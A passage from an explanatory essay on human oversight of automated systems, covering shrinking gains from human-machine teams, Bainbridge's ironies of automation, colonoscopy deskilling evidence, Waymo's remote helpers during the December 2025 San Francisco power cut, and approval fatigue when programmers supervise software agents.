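The table below extends the first example to better machines. The person is still right 80% of the time, the errors are independent, and she never gives up a correct answer.

| Machine's accuracy | Most the team could gain over the better member | Corrections she must accept for any gain | Disagreements in which she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 points | Any | 50% |
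| 90% | 8 points | More than 56% | 31% |
| 95% | 4 points | More than 79% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.8 points | More than 96% | 4% |

As the machine becomes more accurate, the possible gain shrinks and becomes much harder to achieve. In every row, a perfect chooser would still remove four-fifths of the machine's errors. When the machine is 99% accurate, that is a gain of 0.8 percentage points, which may be well worth having if each error kills someone. But to achieve it, the person would have to recognise the one disagreement in about 26 in which she is right.

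The experiments partly support this forecast. Where the machine was better than people, adding people reduced performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that this has happened repeatedly on decisions with checkable answers, except where someone deliberately designed the collaboration. As machines overtake people at more tasks, the machine will be the better decision-maker in more teams.

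However, the gain in inventory control came from a system with a language model, and in the 2026 analysis people and AI performed about equally at creative work, which leaves more room for both to contribute. The table's figures also depend on the person's errors staying independent of the machine's. If engineers remove the machine errors that people also make, the remaining ones may be errors a person would catch, such as KataGo's loss of a ring of stones that an amateur can see is in danger. The possible gain would then shrink more slowly.

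The strongest remaining argument for teams under uncertainty is that people should help most in situations unlike the machine's training. *Confirmation bias* describes the only direct test of this in these sources, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues of three difficult tasks with examples unlike the training data. People with an AI system did not beat the system alone, which counts against the argument. But three tasks can't settle the question, and the systems and the ways of presenting their advice date from 2021. A better test would use current systems, give people information the machine lacks in some cases but not in others, and score the person, the machine and the team separately on familiar and unfamiliar examples.

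## Can people give sound judgement when the machine hands over?

In most of the experiments on machine advice, people considered every case and had time to think. Someone who takes over only when the machine reaches its limits works under worse conditions. She may have had little to do for hours, the case is likely to be difficult, and she may have only seconds to decide. Team designers, supporters of human command and supporters of deferral all keep such a person in reserve, so they need her judgement to be sound at the handover.

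### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is hard for people to give sound judgement when the machine hands over. Most of her examples come from industrial plants in which a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks include handling abnormal situations, but the computer has taken away the routine work that would have prepared operators for them.

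When an operator only monitors the machine, her manual skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored the computer for a long time may perform like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections.

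The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. At the time, many operators of automated plants had run them by hand, but there was concern that later generations would lack that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

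Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

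Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Suppose one plant's automation fails every week and another's fails every ten years. Operators at the first plant get plenty of practice, while many at the second will have had no practice when they face their first real failure. She argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, but later researchers have tested parts of her argument.

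### Routine performance and performance after a failure

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine that recommends an action, for example, is more automated than one that only displays information. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no trend.

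| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, realise that traffic is stopping and expect the car behind to stop late.

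More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make failures harder to handle, as Bainbridge expected. The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, where the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure is weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments that covered this change appear to have measured performance after a failure. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a statistically significant fall of 1% counts as much as one of 50%.

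Most participants were students, and none of the experiments trained participants beforehand on automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. Professional crews may well cope better than students, but a real plant can also fail in ways that experimenters would not think to simulate.

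### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can take the wheel long before she understands the traffic around her. The operator in Tempe took the wheel about one second after she looked up, but that does not show when she understood what was in front of her. An experiment that measures only how long the driver takes to touch the wheel has the same limitation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver takes the wheel 2 seconds after an alarm and needs another 6 seconds to work out which lanes are free. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels 60 metres before she has control and another 180 metres before she knows whether it is safe to swerve. If the hazard is 100 metres away when the alarm sounds, she will have to act before she knows this.

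What drivers do while the car drives makes a large difference to their situation awareness. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving, both with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and with more extensive automation. Of the two, only the more extensive automation allows drivers to turn to something else, because drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road.

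Drivers respond differently to partial automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more, and some found that their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving. A system that measures each driver's attention is therefore safer than one that assumes all drivers behave alike.

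### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People can also become worse at judging without noticing it. *Over-reliance* means checking a machine's output less than its reliability justifies. Suppose a doctor alone finds 80 of 100 growths and a program finds 90, with independent errors. If she keeps searching as carefully as before, she will find 8 of the 10 that the program misses, for a total of 98. If she relaxes and finds only 3 of them, the total is 93. Because this is still better than 80, the hospital has no sign that her own searching has become worse until the program is unavailable.

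Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

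| Period and software | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Over the whole period, the software may have recovered only half of this loss, though someone comparing only the last two rows would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials, which compare examinations with and without AI by the same doctors, may overstate the benefit of AI for this reason.

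But the study was observational, and other things changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline, in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

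If AI did cause it, lost skill is probably not the whole explanation. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half their examinations without the software, so they had little time to lose skill. Reduced attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

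Other evidence on colonoscopy suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". Whether doctors learn from such software or come to rely on it may depend on how they use it, so hospitals have reason to measure how well their own doctors perform without it.

A hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual significance level. It would struggle to detect such a change in one doctor within a few months.

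### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its human backup sits at a desk, sometimes in another country. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven US operators, explains that remote helpers give approvals or clarifications when a car meets a confusing situation, while the car's own system remains responsible for driving. For example, a helper might confirm that a stationary van ahead is parked, but the car's system still decides when and how to pass it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's helpers do not steer or drive, and that only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

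This arrangement avoids some of the problems of the Tempe car. The helper answers a specific question, and the car can wait for her answer. But she has to understand an unfamiliar street quickly from a distance, and she may be wrong. All the companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office says that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

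Whether a helper is free to answer depends on how often the cars ask:

helpers busy on average = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60.

If 100 cars each need one minute of human help every hour, they require 100 × 1/60 helpers on average, or fewer than two. If each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, they require 20.

A company also needs spare capacity, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2.3 minutes with two helpers and less than three seconds with four. Four helpers therefore seem ample for the 100 cars as long as one car's request doesn't make another's more likely, which the formula assumes. A power cut can break that assumption by making every car uncertain for the same reason.

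Suppose four helpers support 100 cars that can each drive for only five minutes before needing help again. The helpers answer four requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and spends the other 20 waiting or being helped, so about 80 of the 100 cars are standing still at any moment.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask a helper to confirm that they can go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At first they mostly went ahead without help, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but by evening their requests were overloading the helpers.

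The cars waited until they got an answer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or more. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the first figure probably counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for emergency services. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, says at least three of the cars obstructed emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service, and people had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

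In February, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Assuming every car is on the road and each request takes one minute, the helpers can keep up only if each car asks for help less than once every 43 minutes. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when most cars never meet a dark traffic signal. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

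The power cut also exposes a weakness in the deferral rule, which weighs the expected reduction in errors against the downsides of asking for help. Suppose a car has a 0.3% chance of making a mistake at a dark signal, and a helper reduces it to 0.1%. A ten-second wait may be worthwhile for that reduction, but a 20-minute wait in a traffic lane may not be. The wait depends on how many other cars are requesting help, which a car can't take into account if it uses information only from its own junction. If many cars each wait for help because waiting is sensible for one car, they can block traffic across a city.

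Waymo's remedy is to have its cars ask for help less often. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars need not consult a human helper at dark traffic signals. This gives the cars information they lacked, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions.

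Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which is some evidence that the cars can manage. If the crossings were independent, the true incident rate is probably below about 1 in 2,300, at 95% confidence. But helpers confirmed some of the crossings, so not all of them show what the cars would do alone.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise software agents face a similarly large number of requests, but a single programmer may have to answer all of them. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code replace some approval with monitoring. This doesn't show how many harmful actions they or new users caught, which is what matters for safety.

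A high approval rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one would do serious harm. A programmer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time, and on an ordinary day she gets no sign that she has stopped checking. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take her 100 minutes a day. Agents are meant to save that time, so she has a strong reason to stop reading, which fits Simon Willison's remark about confirmation fatigue.

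A person who reads a request may still be unable to judge it. Bainbridge observed that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. A programmer can easily understand an agent's request to delete a folder if the agent explains why the folder is unnecessary and lists what it contains. If the agent gives only the command, the programmer has to reconstruct an hour of its work or trust the agent.

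Companies could measure how well approval works by inserting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how often people refuse them. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer if its failure rate is artificially raised to keep them alert. But a few test requests a month, announced in advance, would measure attention without making the agent seem unreliable.

### Remedies

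An earlier warning helps only if it leaves enough time to understand the situation. Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a process fails. If it can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If it fails within seconds, an automatic system has to respond, and if no reliable one is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By that standard, no alarm could make a distracted driver a good safeguard against a hazard two seconds away.

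For slower failures, such as ice building up on a wing while the autopilot corrects for it, the machine has to report trouble before it reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor the process for unusual movements. Waymo could likewise have monitored the number of requests across its whole fleet. A sharp rise would have revealed a common cause well before every helper was busy, even if each request looked routine.

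Practice has to match the skill that people will need. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if manual control is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she would teach general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did so much unassisted work, which suggests that regular unassisted work may not be enough. The results do not rule out that training would help if doctors learned afterwards what they had missed.

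Requiring people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer should reduce over-reliance, because they can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. The 2014 meta-analysis supports this indirectly, since people coped better with failures when they had still been choosing the actions. But they then spend as long on each case as they would without the machine. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A hospital could limit the burden by requiring independent judgement in a random tenth of cases, which would also show whether its doctors' skills were declining.

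Sending people fewer requests gives them time to review each one carefully. If the programmer's agent asked only about the ten actions a day that delete data, spend money or send information outside the company, she could give each 30 seconds and finish in five minutes. This works only if the harmful action is among the ten. To check that, someone would have to review a sample of the actions the agent takes without asking, as with the decisions that a deferring machine makes itself.

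The remaining remedy is to make waiting safe, so that nobody has to judge in a hurry. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes between a car that simply pauses while it waits for help and one that keeps driving safely or reaches a low-risk state. A car that pulls over at the kerb can wait 20 minutes with little harm to others, but one that stops in a junction may block an ambulance within seconds.

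Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. An earlier order might have kept more streets clear. Designers therefore need to test a default with the whole fleet waiting at once, because a stop that is safe for one car may be dangerous when hundreds stop together. They also need to give people on the street a way to get a car moved. Since July 2026, California has required operators to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.
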